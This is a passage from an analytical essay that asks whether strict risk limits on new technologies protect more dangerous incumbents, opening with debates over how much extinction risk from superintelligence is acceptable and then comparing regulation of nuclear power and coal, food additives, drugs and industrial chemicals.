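Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, also objects that surgical patients consent to their operations, whereas nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he concedes that waiting for everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority". He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, and a seriously ill person might well answer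 differently. There is still a real gap in the surgery comparison, because a healthy person who refused the risk from superintelligence would be exposed to it anyway.

### Fear of the unfamiliar

The debunking version, which is about motives, needs premise 3 and a psychological form of premise 4, namely that people want strict limits on AI because AI is new to them. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), attributed part of the alarm to prejudice against metal minds and part to "simply fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance". In his blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he drew a parallel with nuclear energy, writing that the public had pictured it unusually vividly fifty years earlier and "basically voted no". Lobel lists several biases that could produce the same effect, including a preference for whatever is already in place and a distrust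 of anything artificial.

Others point to past fears of new technology. A Cato Institute briefing paper (2024) on AI and free expression has a section titled "New technology, same moral panic". Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church hailed the printing press as a "divine art" before it began banning books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion", and in 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comics turned children into delinquents. Arkoudas adds that some people once expected railway passengers to melt at 50 miles an hour.

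The writers chose these stories because the fears proved foolish. To judge how far to trust public alarm, one would also have to count the times it was justified and the times, as with thalidomide, when nobody was alarmed but should have been. Most of Dickinson's examples also concern media, and something like a comic book could not have killed millions of people.

Fear of the unfamiliar is also a poor explanation for alarm among people who build AI, even if their alarm is mistaken. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found the field, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. One reader made a similar point to Hanson, writing that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared superhuman AI.

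Hanson's better argument is about fairness. Human cultures change, and he expects them to change much faster in the coming century, so our descendants will probably hold values that we would dislike, with or without AI. He asks why it should matter so much whether the successors who displace us are biological or mechanical. He admits that most people expect even distant descendants to share more of their values than an AI would, though he thinks they can't explain why. A more obvious difference is that people who dread AI expect it to kill everyone now alive, whereas children with unfamiliar values have mostly not killed their parents.

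Even a successful debunking would not show that a strict tolerance is wrong. If people wanted low limits purely out of fear, their preference would not be evidence that AI is dangerous, but AI might still be dangerous.

### A lower limit for extinction

Defenders of a very strict limit mostly deny premise 4. They say the limit is strict because of what humanity could lose, and that they would demand the same of an old technology with the same worst case. Stuart Russell even takes his benchmark from an ancient hazard. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk of extinction from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids". This standard treats a new extinction risk like an old one. A different objection is that asteroids offer no benefits,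 and people might reasonably accept a higher risk from something that could also cure their diseases.

Intuitions differ on how much higher the tolerance should be. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and the two relatives in the back seat. Any sane passenger would refuse to take that risk for such a trivial gain, but one who was bleeding to death on the way to hospital might tell the driver to jump. Bostrom's operating theatre example supports the opposite answer from Häggström's taxi largely because it offers an enormous benefit instead of a tiny one.

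Another reason for a separate limit doesn't depend on the size of the benefit in any single case. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* points out that a society willing to hear arguments for gambling with extinction will hear them repeatedly, as it did with the first nuclear bomb and the first particle accelerators. If each gamble carried a 1 per cent risk, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving 69 of them. A society can learn from a failed drug or dam, but not from its own extinction. Bostrom could reply that one large gamble might replace a long series of smaller ones, since he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence would reduce the other threats to human survival.

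## Nuclear power and coal under unequal standards

The United States never created the single agency for electric power that Huber wanted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulate the smoke from coal plants. Nuclear power was the newer technology and competes directly with coal, so comparing the two is a good test of whether strict standards for a new technology keep a more dangerous one in use.

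### Limits on radiation and limits on smoke

The NRC caps the radiation dose that a licensee may give any member of the public at 100 millirem a year. Estimates from the 1970s put the average American's dose from natural sources at about 130 millirem a year. A stricter limit of 25 millirem applies to nuclear power operations. Even below the limits, operators must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a requirement known as ALARA.

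*Radiological Impact of Airborne Effluents of Coal-Fired and Nuclear Power Plants* (McBride, Moore and colleagues, 1977) described what ALARA meant for reactor design. The NRC's guides set a goal of keeping the whole-body dose from airborne releases to 5 millirem a year. An operator also had to add equipment whenever it cost less than about $1,000 for each person-rem avoided among people living within 50 miles. A person-rem is 1,000 millirem to one person, or the same total spread over many people.

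For accidents, the NRC adopted two safety goals in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year. The plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer, or about one in 500,000 a year.

Coal plants aren't held to this standard. Federal limits cover their soot, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury, but not radioactivity as such, and include exemptions for many older plants. An operator who meets the limits generally has no duty to keep reducing the harm. In *Mortality Risk from United States Coal Electricity Generation* (2023), Henneman and colleagues estimated that fine particles from coal plants killed about 43,000 older Americans a year between 1999 and 2007, nearly 2 per cent of all deaths in the country. That figure is for the whole coal fleet and the NRC's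 goals are for single reactors, but the gap between them is still very wide.

The two sets of rules also treat missing evidence differently. The NRC's radiation standards rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. When the NRC last overhauled the standards in 1991, it admitted that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the model as a policy choice because there was also no convincing evidence of a safe threshold. An older NRC comparison of the two fuels found much greater uncertainty about coal, for which the data on most of the main pollutants were "sparse and equivocal". Coal didn't face stricter rules as a result, which fits Huber's complaint that ignorance counts against the new product and in favour of the old one.

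### Radiation from a coal plant

The best-known comparison of the two fuels is about radiation. Coal contains traces of uranium and thorium, and some of this leaves the chimney with the ash. McBride's team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated the radiation doses from a model coal plant and from models of the two common types of American reactor. All three had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and stood on the same imaginary site in the Midwest, with the weather of St Louis and 3.5 million people within 55 miles.

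| Yearly dose | Coal plant | Boiling-water reactor | Pressurised-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed neighbour, whole body (millirem) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Most exposed neighbour, bone (millirem) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Most exposed neighbour, thyroid (millirem) | 1.9 | 36.9 | 3.8 |
| Whole population, whole body, all food local (person-rem) | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| Whole population, whole body, no food local (person-rem) | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

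The *Science* version, *Radiological impact of airborne effluents of coal and nuclear plants* (1978), reported that population doses from coal were typically higher than those from reactors that met government regulations. However, the most exposed neighbour of the coal plant received a smaller whole-body dose than the neighbour of the boiling-water reactor, so the finding is oversimplified when it is retold, as it often is, as "coal plants are more radioactive than nuclear plants".

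The population result depends heavily on how much of people's food is grown locally. Most of the dose from coal comes from radium and other particles that rain washes onto crops and pasture, and the main calculation assumed that everybody ate only local food. When local food made up 30 per cent of the diet, the coal plant still gave a slightly higher dose than either reactor, but at 10 per cent it gave a lower dose than both.

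Another assumption, that the model plant released only 1 per cent of its ash, favoured coal. Federal rules required this of new plants, but McBride and colleagues reported an average of 8 per cent for plants operating in 1972. Because the dose rises in proportion to the ash released, a coal plant releasing 8 per cent would have given the population about 10 person-rem even if nobody ate local food, more than twice the figure for either reactor. The finding was therefore fairly robust for the coal plants of the time, but less so for a plant with good filters.

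The bone dose shows the inequality in the rules most clearly. The coal plant's dose was 18.2 millirem, above the 15 millirem that the NRC's guides allowed a reactor for any single organ. The model boiling-water reactor exceeded the same guide for the thyroid, partly because the calculation put a dairy cow at the plant's fence all year. The owner of a real reactor would have had to reduce that dose before operating, while the coal plant's owner didn't have to do anything about the bone dose.

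### Deaths per unit of electricity

Radiation accounts for very little of the harm coal does to people, though. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03. A plant like McBride's would produce about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so at this rate it would kill about 170 people annually. Its radiation would kill about one person a century, on the usual estimate of one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem.

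The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European plants by Markandya and Wilkinson in *The Lancet*. Air pollution causes nearly all of the deaths, and accidents, including those in mines, cause the rest. The nuclear figure is the sum of 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011, divided by the world's nuclear output since 1965, about 97,000 terawatt-hours. Almost all of the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation and its aftermath. Neither figure includes deaths from climate change, which would make coal look worse.

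Coal's death rate also depends on the plant's equipment. Henneman's team estimated that American coal plants caused only 1,600 deaths in 2020, after many had closed and others had fitted scrubbers. That is about 2 deaths per terawatt-hour, a twelfth of the European figure. On a fair comparison, nuclear power today is between 70 and 800 times safer than coal, depending on how dirty the coal plant is.

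Averages like these can mislead when a hazard is fat-tailed, because one accident larger than any so far could change them. The toll of Chernobyl is also disputed, with some estimates as high as 60,000 eventual cancer deaths. That estimate would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still well below even the cleaner American coal. Nuclear accidents would have to have killed about 2.4 million people by now to match coal at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about 200,000 to match it at 2. It is hard to imagine any reactor accident killing 2.4 million people, but 200,000 is less implausible, so the case for nuclear power over well-filtered coal depends more on accidents staying rare.

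Still, a reactor holds a finite amount of fuel and can contaminate only so much land, which limits how bad an accident can be. Russell and Häggström fear an AI catastrophe with no survivors, which has no such limit. Even if the risk tolerance for reactors is too strict, this kind of arithmetic would not apply to AI.

The other doubt is whether nuclear power has a good record because of the strict rules, as it surely does in part. Chernobyl's reactor had no Western-style containment building, whereas the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did, and it released little radioactivity when part of its core melted in 1979. The death rates show that reactors under strict rules are safer than coal plants under loose ones. They don't show how safe reactors would be under loose rules, or which requirements are useful, like containment, and which are not. Supporters of nuclear power can reply that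 the death total is small even though it includes Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union built and ran to much lower standards. That is a good reply to the claim that lax regulation would make nuclear power as deadly as coal, but it doesn't justify removing any particular rule.

### What happened when reactors closed

None of this affects the case against closing a reactor that already meets strict rules, because its safety equipment is in place whether or not it closes. Germany did roughly this after Fukushima, when it shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what the closures changed. They found that, mostly, coal plants ran more and Germany imported more electricity.

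The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported on an earlier working paper by the same economists, which found that local air pollution had risen by around 12 per cent and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. This pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of a total yearly cost of $12.2 billion. The published version gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The deaths are inferred from pollution rather than counted individually, and their cost depends on the monetary value assigned to a life. But the direction of the result seems solid. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly data and found that the closures had increased avoidable carbon emissions.

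Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the risk or cost of an accident to think that avoiding it justified the phase-out. Rough calculations support this. If a Chernobyl-sized accident eventually kills 4,000 people, a common middle estimate, the closed reactors would have needed to cause one about every four years to match the phase-out's 1,100 deaths a year. An accident also empties towns. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. To match the yearly cost of the phase-out, the closed German reactors would have needed an accident that expensive every 20 to 60 years. The whole world, with more than 400 reactors, has had two accidents on anything like that scale.

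*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that when Japan shut down its nuclear plants, imported fossil fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists tested this by checking whether a given temperature was deadlier when electricity cost more. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. These figures cover only the effect of higher prices and exclude any deaths from dirtier air.

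World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* compared this toll with the deaths from the evacuation and found the shutdown worse. By the official count of about 2,300 deaths from the aftermath in Fukushima prefecture, that is true only if one accepts the extrapolation to the whole country. Either way, it is the wrong comparison, because keeping the other reactors off could not undo the accident. The shutdown's toll should be compared with the deaths expected from a further accident if those reactors had kept running. The shutdown saved lives only if that expected toll was more than about 1,100 a year, which is very hard to believe, though some reactors may have needed repairs or better tsunami protection before restarting.

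These two studies are probably the best evidence for premise 2, the claim that strictness does harm by keeping worse hazards in use. They are weaker evidence of new-risk bias, because by 2011 both countries had been running reactors for decades. A frightening accident changed their governments' minds, and dread explains that change better than novelty does.

### How much safety rules added to the cost

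Any harm in the United States came more slowly. Strict rules may have made new reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than they had expected, and interest rates were high, so the cancellations alone don't show what effect the rules had.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, found that later nuclear plants of a standard design cost more than the first one, whereas in manufacturing later units usually cost less. "Soft" costs such as supervising the workforce contributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Labour productivity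 at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected.

This is evidence against the claim that regulation alone killed nuclear power, but regulation still contributed to the costs. Some of the supervision was there because safety rules required more inspection and paperwork, and a rule that changes halfway through construction can leave a whole crew idle, so safety costs are hard to separate from management costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which built many reactors derived from American designs. So a country can license reactors and still build them more cheaply over time. No one knows how many American coal plants would have closed early if nuclear rules had been milder, so the number of deaths that premise 2 attributes to the actual rules is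 equally uncertain.

### The NRC's revision of its radiation rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The agency had rejected three petitions against the model in 2021. Some of the petitions' supporters had argued that low doses of radiation are good for people. The agency had also defended ALARA, arguing that the rule requires only reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose.

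The NRC announced its new proposal on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would be the most significant change to the radiation standards since 1991. It keeps the dose limits for workers and the public, and the American Institute of Physics reported that it also keeps the linear model. But it replaces ALARA with what the agency calls a graded approach, which requires more demanding precautions as a worker's dose gets closer to the limit. The proposal would also allow case-by-case exceptions to the public dose limits, and the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* noted that existing operators could keep their current programmes. The NRC cited global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI as one reason for urgency.

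The agency's main complaint is that operators have applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". The complaint has some merit. The NRC values a person-rem avoided at $5,200, or about $10 million per cancer death prevented, and says many in the industry spend significantly more. Money spent at that price to avoid tiny doses could save more lives elsewhere.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press, 2026). He expected little change at existing large reactors and more benefit for companies designing small new ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the agency was weakening protection while confirming the science behind it (*NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities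 at Risk*, 2026). Pappas also warned that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses (*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, 2026).

The critics are right about the logic. If risk is proportional to dose, a higher dose means more expected cancers even below the limit, so pointing out that the limits haven't changed doesn't answer them. Under its own model, the NRC can defend the change only by arguing that the extra safety isn't worth the money.

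However, the agency expects the proposal to save industry only about $9.5 million a year. American reactors produce nearly 800 terawatt-hours annually, so even if they got all of the saving, it would be roughly one cent per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits that the agency couldn't quantify, and designers of new reactors might save more. At $5,200 per person-rem, the saving justifies the change only if it adds less than about 1,800 person-rem a year, or roughly one eventual cancer death. ALARA may well be too strict at the margin, but by these figures it can hardly be what made nuclear power lose to coal.

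*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in late August that the NRC was still preparing to drop the ALARA requirement. At a meeting covered by AIP, officials had said to expect final rules in November. The Energy Department, which oversees its own reactors and some experimental ones, had already dropped ALARA.

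## Food additives, drugs and chemicals against their older rivals

American law has also treated old products differently from new ones in food, medicine and industrial chemicals. These fields offer many more cases than coal and nuclear power alone for testing whether strict rules protect a dangerous incumbent. In some of them, the rules do not favour the old product.

### Added and natural substances in food

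A 1958 US law requires the makers of food additives to prove them safe before selling them. Its Delaney clause forbids the FDA from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The ban applies however small the risk and, as the economist Viscusi (2006) complained in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, even if the food naturally contains worse carcinogens. The FDA can act against a food's natural constituents only if the usual amount would ordinarily make the food harmful.

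The clause applies to substances added to food, however long people have been eating them. In January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3, a dye that had been in American food since 1907. The dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that the agency doesn't think occurs in people, but the clause allows no exception on those grounds. The dye's age still seems to have delayed the food ban, because the FDA had already banned it from cosmetics in 1990.

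Substances "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, do not legally count as additives and so need no approval. This exemption protected familiar ingredients, much as grandfathering would. But HHS, the US health department, notes that since 1958 manufacturers have also been free to decide for themselves that a substance qualifies, even a new one, without notifying the FDA. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and the company that sold it blamed tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never reviewed. In such cases regulation treats a new hazard more leniently than premise 1 of the objection predicts.

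The exemption's worst failure was partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats. They had been in American kitchens since 1911, but the FDA did not withdraw their GRAS status until 2015. Government scientists had estimated that removing them could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. All the additives banned under the Delaney clause would probably not have killed as many. This is strong evidence that the law was too easy on an old hazard, and the remedy was to regulate that hazard. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because cooks could already have used other fats, which no strict rule was keeping off the market.

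In August 2026 the FDA proposed to require companies to notify it when they decide that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), is open for comment until 9 December. It would not create a screening system, because companies could start selling an ingredient before submitting a notice and continue while the agency reviewed it, according to *Self-GRAS No More?* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. FDA officials repeated in an October webinar that GRAS ingredients would remain exempt from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

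Ingredients already on sale would get an easier route, because their makers would not have to submit safety data at the outset (Beveridge & Diamond, *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that this left "a major gap" for the thousands of chemicals already in food (CSPI (2026)). The FDA could still ask for full notices later, and HHS says the FDA now has its first systematic process for reassessing substances on the market.

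### Saccharin and cyclamate

Saccharin and cyclamate were the two artificial sweeteners in American diet drinks of the 1960s, and manufacturers often mixed them. In 1969 researchers reported bladder tumours in rats that had eaten a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin, and the FDA banned cyclamate. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats fed saccharin alone. Canada then banned saccharin as a food additive, while still allowing cyclamate as a table-top sweetener. The FDA proposed to ban saccharin too, but by then it was the only artificial sweetener Americans had, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label.

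Huber concluded that one of the two countries must have banned the safer sweetener and kept the more dangerous one. The FDA could not find out which country that was, because American law did not let it compare the two sweeteners once it had decided that both caused cancer.

Later evidence suggests that each country banned a sweetener that is harmless at ordinary doses. In rats, saccharin forms crystals that irritate the bladder, but this doesn't seem to happen in people. The United States dropped the warning label in 2000, and Canada readmitted saccharin in 2014. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1985 that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, but the American ban remains. The case illustrates well how crude the Delaney clause is. Comparing the two sweeteners would have saved very few lives, though, because both are nearly harmless,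 so the case is a poor example of strict rules leading to deaths.

The United States kept saccharin, which chemists discovered in 1879, and Canada kept cyclamate, which they discovered in 1937, so novelty does not explain what happened. The availability of alternatives explains the American decisions better. People who lost cyclamate in 1969 could switch to saccharin, but people who lost saccharin in 1977 would have had only sugar. This supports Huber's political point that legislators listen to people who are about to lose something they use.

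### Carcinogens in ordinary food

If the Delaney clause applied to the natural chemicals in food, it would ban many common foods. The biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleague Lois Gold collected the results of animal cancer tests and compared natural with synthetic chemicals. Of the chemicals tested in both rats and mice, Ames and Gold (2000) counted 79 of 139 natural ones (57 per cent) and 271 of 451 synthetic ones (60 per cent) as carcinogens. Plants make their own pesticides to fend off insects and fungi, and 37 of the 71 tested were carcinogenic. Ames and Gold estimate that Americans eat about 1.5 grams of these natural pesticides a day, more than 10,000 times the weight of the synthetic pesticide residues in their food.

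Ames and Gold argued that a positive animal test is weak evidence that a pesticide, natural or synthetic, is dangerous at the levels found in food, so they did not think that eating cabbage was killing people. In their account, laboratories give the animals nearly toxic doses, which kill cells. The surviving cells divide to replace them, and each division is another chance for a mutation. This extra division doesn't occur at the low doses people normally get.

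Critics replied that testers pick chemicals they already suspect, so the tests exaggerate how common carcinogens are. spiked's *Risk, cancer and manmade chemicals* (2005) answered that even experts could not predict the results well, and that 55 per cent of the chemicals tested were not mutagens, which are the obvious suspects. Testers may still have picked too many mutagens, because mutagens may be much rarer among chemicals in general. But 50 per cent of the non-mutagens were carcinogenic, compared with 80 per cent of the mutagens, so about half of a sample with no mutagens would still have been carcinogenic. Picking too many mutagens can therefore explain only a small part of the result. Testers may have had other reasons for suspicion, though, and 71 natural pesticides are a tiny sample of the thousands that people eat.

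Other objections are that the count does not measure how potent each chemical is, and that some synthetic chemicals, such as DDT, build up in body fat. Some toxicologists also dispute the cell-division explanation, since some chemicals make cells divide without causing tumours. Still, a National Research Council committee broadly agreed with Ames and Gold in 1996. It judged that most individual chemicals in the diet, natural or synthetic, are present at levels too low to matter much for cancer, and that the natural ones might be the greater concern.

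So the law treats similar risks very differently, as stated in premise 1, although it distinguishes natural from synthetic rather than old from new. This is partly excusable, because a drinks company can leave out a dye cheaply, whereas the only way to avoid the natural carcinogens in coffee is to do without coffee.

Viscusi (1995), in *Carcinogen Regulation*, tested whether regulators respond to the severity of a cancer risk or to its origin. Severity played "a very small role", and whether a chemical was synthetic mattered most. Viscusi and Jahn Hakes published a fuller analysis in 1998, using more than 350 chemicals that laboratories had tested for carcinogenicity. Among equally potent chemicals, synthetic ones were more likely to be regulated, but this difference came from the FDA's decisions. The FDA was also less likely to regulate more potent chemicals. The EPA was more likely to regulate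 them, and OSHA seemed to be too, though the evidence was less clear.

The Delaney clause would produce roughly this pattern, because it requires the FDA to ban even weakly carcinogenic additives. A general prejudice among regulators fits the pattern less well, since the EPA's staff presumably had the same fears as everyone else. Neither study measured novelty, and by the 1990s many synthetic chemicals had been in use for half a century.

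An agency can also end up stricter with unfamiliar chemicals even when no rule mentions their age or origin. To estimate how much of a pollutant people take in, the EPA multiplies its concentration by the rate and duration of intake, and tends to use a high figure for each. Viscusi calculated that if the three factors vary independently and the EPA uses the 95th percentile for each, the real risk has a 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 chance, or one in 8,000, of being as high as the EPA's estimate. This is too low, because the real risk can also reach the estimate when a higher value for one factor makes up for a lower value for another. If the three vary equally widely and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about one in 450. But Viscusi is right that the cautious assumptions compound, and they compound more when people know less, because wider uncertainty puts the 95th percentile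 further above the average. A poorly studied chemical will therefore look worse than a well-studied one with the same average risk. Aldy and Viscusi (2014), in *Environmental Risk and Uncertainty*, treat this as a form of aversion to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The best-known success of screening was the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide. A company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety until the birth defects came to light in Europe in late 1961. About 5,000 affected children were born in West Germany, where the drug was on sale for four years. The United States had more than three times as many people, so a single year of sales at the German rate might have harmed about 4,000 American children. About 17 were actually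 harmed, most of them by samples the company had given doctors to try out.

Thalidomide is also an awkward case for Huber's plan to compare new products with the ones they replace. Its makers sold it as a safer alternative to barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, and the evidence then available gave that claim some support. Barbiturate overdoses killed many people, while a fatal overdose of thalidomide was very difficult. An agency that compared the known risks of the two drugs might well have approved the new one. The comparison would have missed thalidomide's harm because nobody had looked for harm of that kind.

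In response, Congress passed a stricter drug law in 1962. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under a 1938 law that already required proof of safety. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement that manufacturers prove, in controlled trials, that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the case supports screening for safety but doesn't show whether the added requirement was worth having.

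The new requirement also applied to some old drugs. Medicines from before 1938 could largely escape it, but the FDA reviewed those it had approved between 1938 and 1962. It found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products, nearly a third, ineffective.

Colchicine, an ancient remedy for gout, was one of the drugs that escaped review. When a company ran modern trials to get it approved in 2009, they showed that a low dose worked as well as the customary high one, with fewer side effects. Patients had been taking too much for decades because nobody was required to test the dose. But approval also gave the company exclusive rights, and it raised the price of a pill from about 9 cents to nearly $5.

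### The cost of approving drugs slowly

In a 1973 article, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to add up the effects of the 1962 law. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have been introduced without the law, and he attributed the whole fall to it. He found little sign that the drugs kept off the market were the useless ones. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

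Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs. The number had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy at the time. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the two countries and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American conditions accounted for a further halving, which is still a large effect.

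William Wardell, a pharmacologist, coined the term "drug lag" for the delay in getting medicines that other countries already had. He found that between 1962 and 1971, new drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one. Wardell estimated that one of them, a heart drug called practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain withdrew practolol from general use in 1975 because it was damaging patients' eyes and sometimes their abdomens. Similar drugs without these side effects later became standard treatment, so Wardell was right that people died because of the delay, but a cautious agency had some reason to refuse the drug he chose as his example.

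The clearest evidence on delay comes from a later reform. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. By the 2000s the FDA usually decided sooner than its European and Canadian counterparts.

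This supports premise 2 better than anything in the history of food additives, since people died waiting for drugs that worked. It also suggests a different remedy from the one the objection proposes. Much of the harm had come from slow reviews, which an agency can speed up without accepting more risk. Congress got most of the benefit by paying for more reviewers, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

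How much proof regulators should demand for a new drug seems to depend on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argued in 2019 that the usual limit on false positives in drug trials, a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, is far too strict for pancreatic cancer. They put the best limit at about 25 per cent, because patients have so few alternatives. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they put it at 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so there the FDA was too lenient. Viscusi and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have added that trying an uncertain drug produces information that is lost if regulators refuse it.

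### Old and new industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) came closest to pure grandfathering. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay on the market, and the EPA could restrict one only by proving that it posed an "unreasonable risk". In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's ban on most uses of asbestos, which had taken ten years to prepare, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. After failing to ban even asbestos, the EPA was unlikely to succeed in banning any other chemical, and it barely tried for the next 25 years.

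New chemicals needed a review, but it was much weaker than the one for drugs. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before manufacture, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The company did not have to run any tests first, and only about 15 per cent of the notices included health or safety data. By 2005 the EPA had acted on about a tenth of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed. The law favoured old chemicals, but it let in most new ones too, so it is hard to argue that it kept many safer substitutes off the market.

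In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Sachs (2011) argued that basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in cookware, toys and cosmetics because the burden of proof was on the EPA. Manufacturers had no reason to find out whether their products were dangerous. Sachs wanted them to show that their chemicals posed no significant risk, much as drug companies do. He argued that the law could still take benefits into account by letting a company meet its burden by proving that a chemical's benefits outweighed its costs. The European Union had moved in this direction in 2007, when it began requiring companies to register safety data for both old and new chemicals. That removes much of the difference in how the two are treated by making the rules for old chemicals stricter, a remedy that critics of new-risk bias seldom propose.

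Congress went part of the way in 2016. The EPA must now work through existing chemicals in order of priority and decide whether each is an unreasonable risk without regard to cost, although it considers cost when choosing the restrictions. It no longer has to pick the least burdensome one. For new chemicals, silence no longer counts as consent, and a company must wait for the EPA to make a finding. The reform therefore made the law stricter for both, but the EPA still has to prove its case against an old chemical. (For pesticides, which have their own law, Congress had ordered a re-review of the old products much earlier.)

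A recent ruling shows how heavy that burden remains. Fumes from methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, have killed dozens of American workers and consumers. The EPA banned most uses of it in 2024. On 15 September 2026 the appeals court that had overturned the asbestos ban also overturned this one, along with the EPA's finding of unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court held that the agency's analysis lacked substantial evidence and did not use the best available science. The EPA must now reconsider both the ban and the finding.

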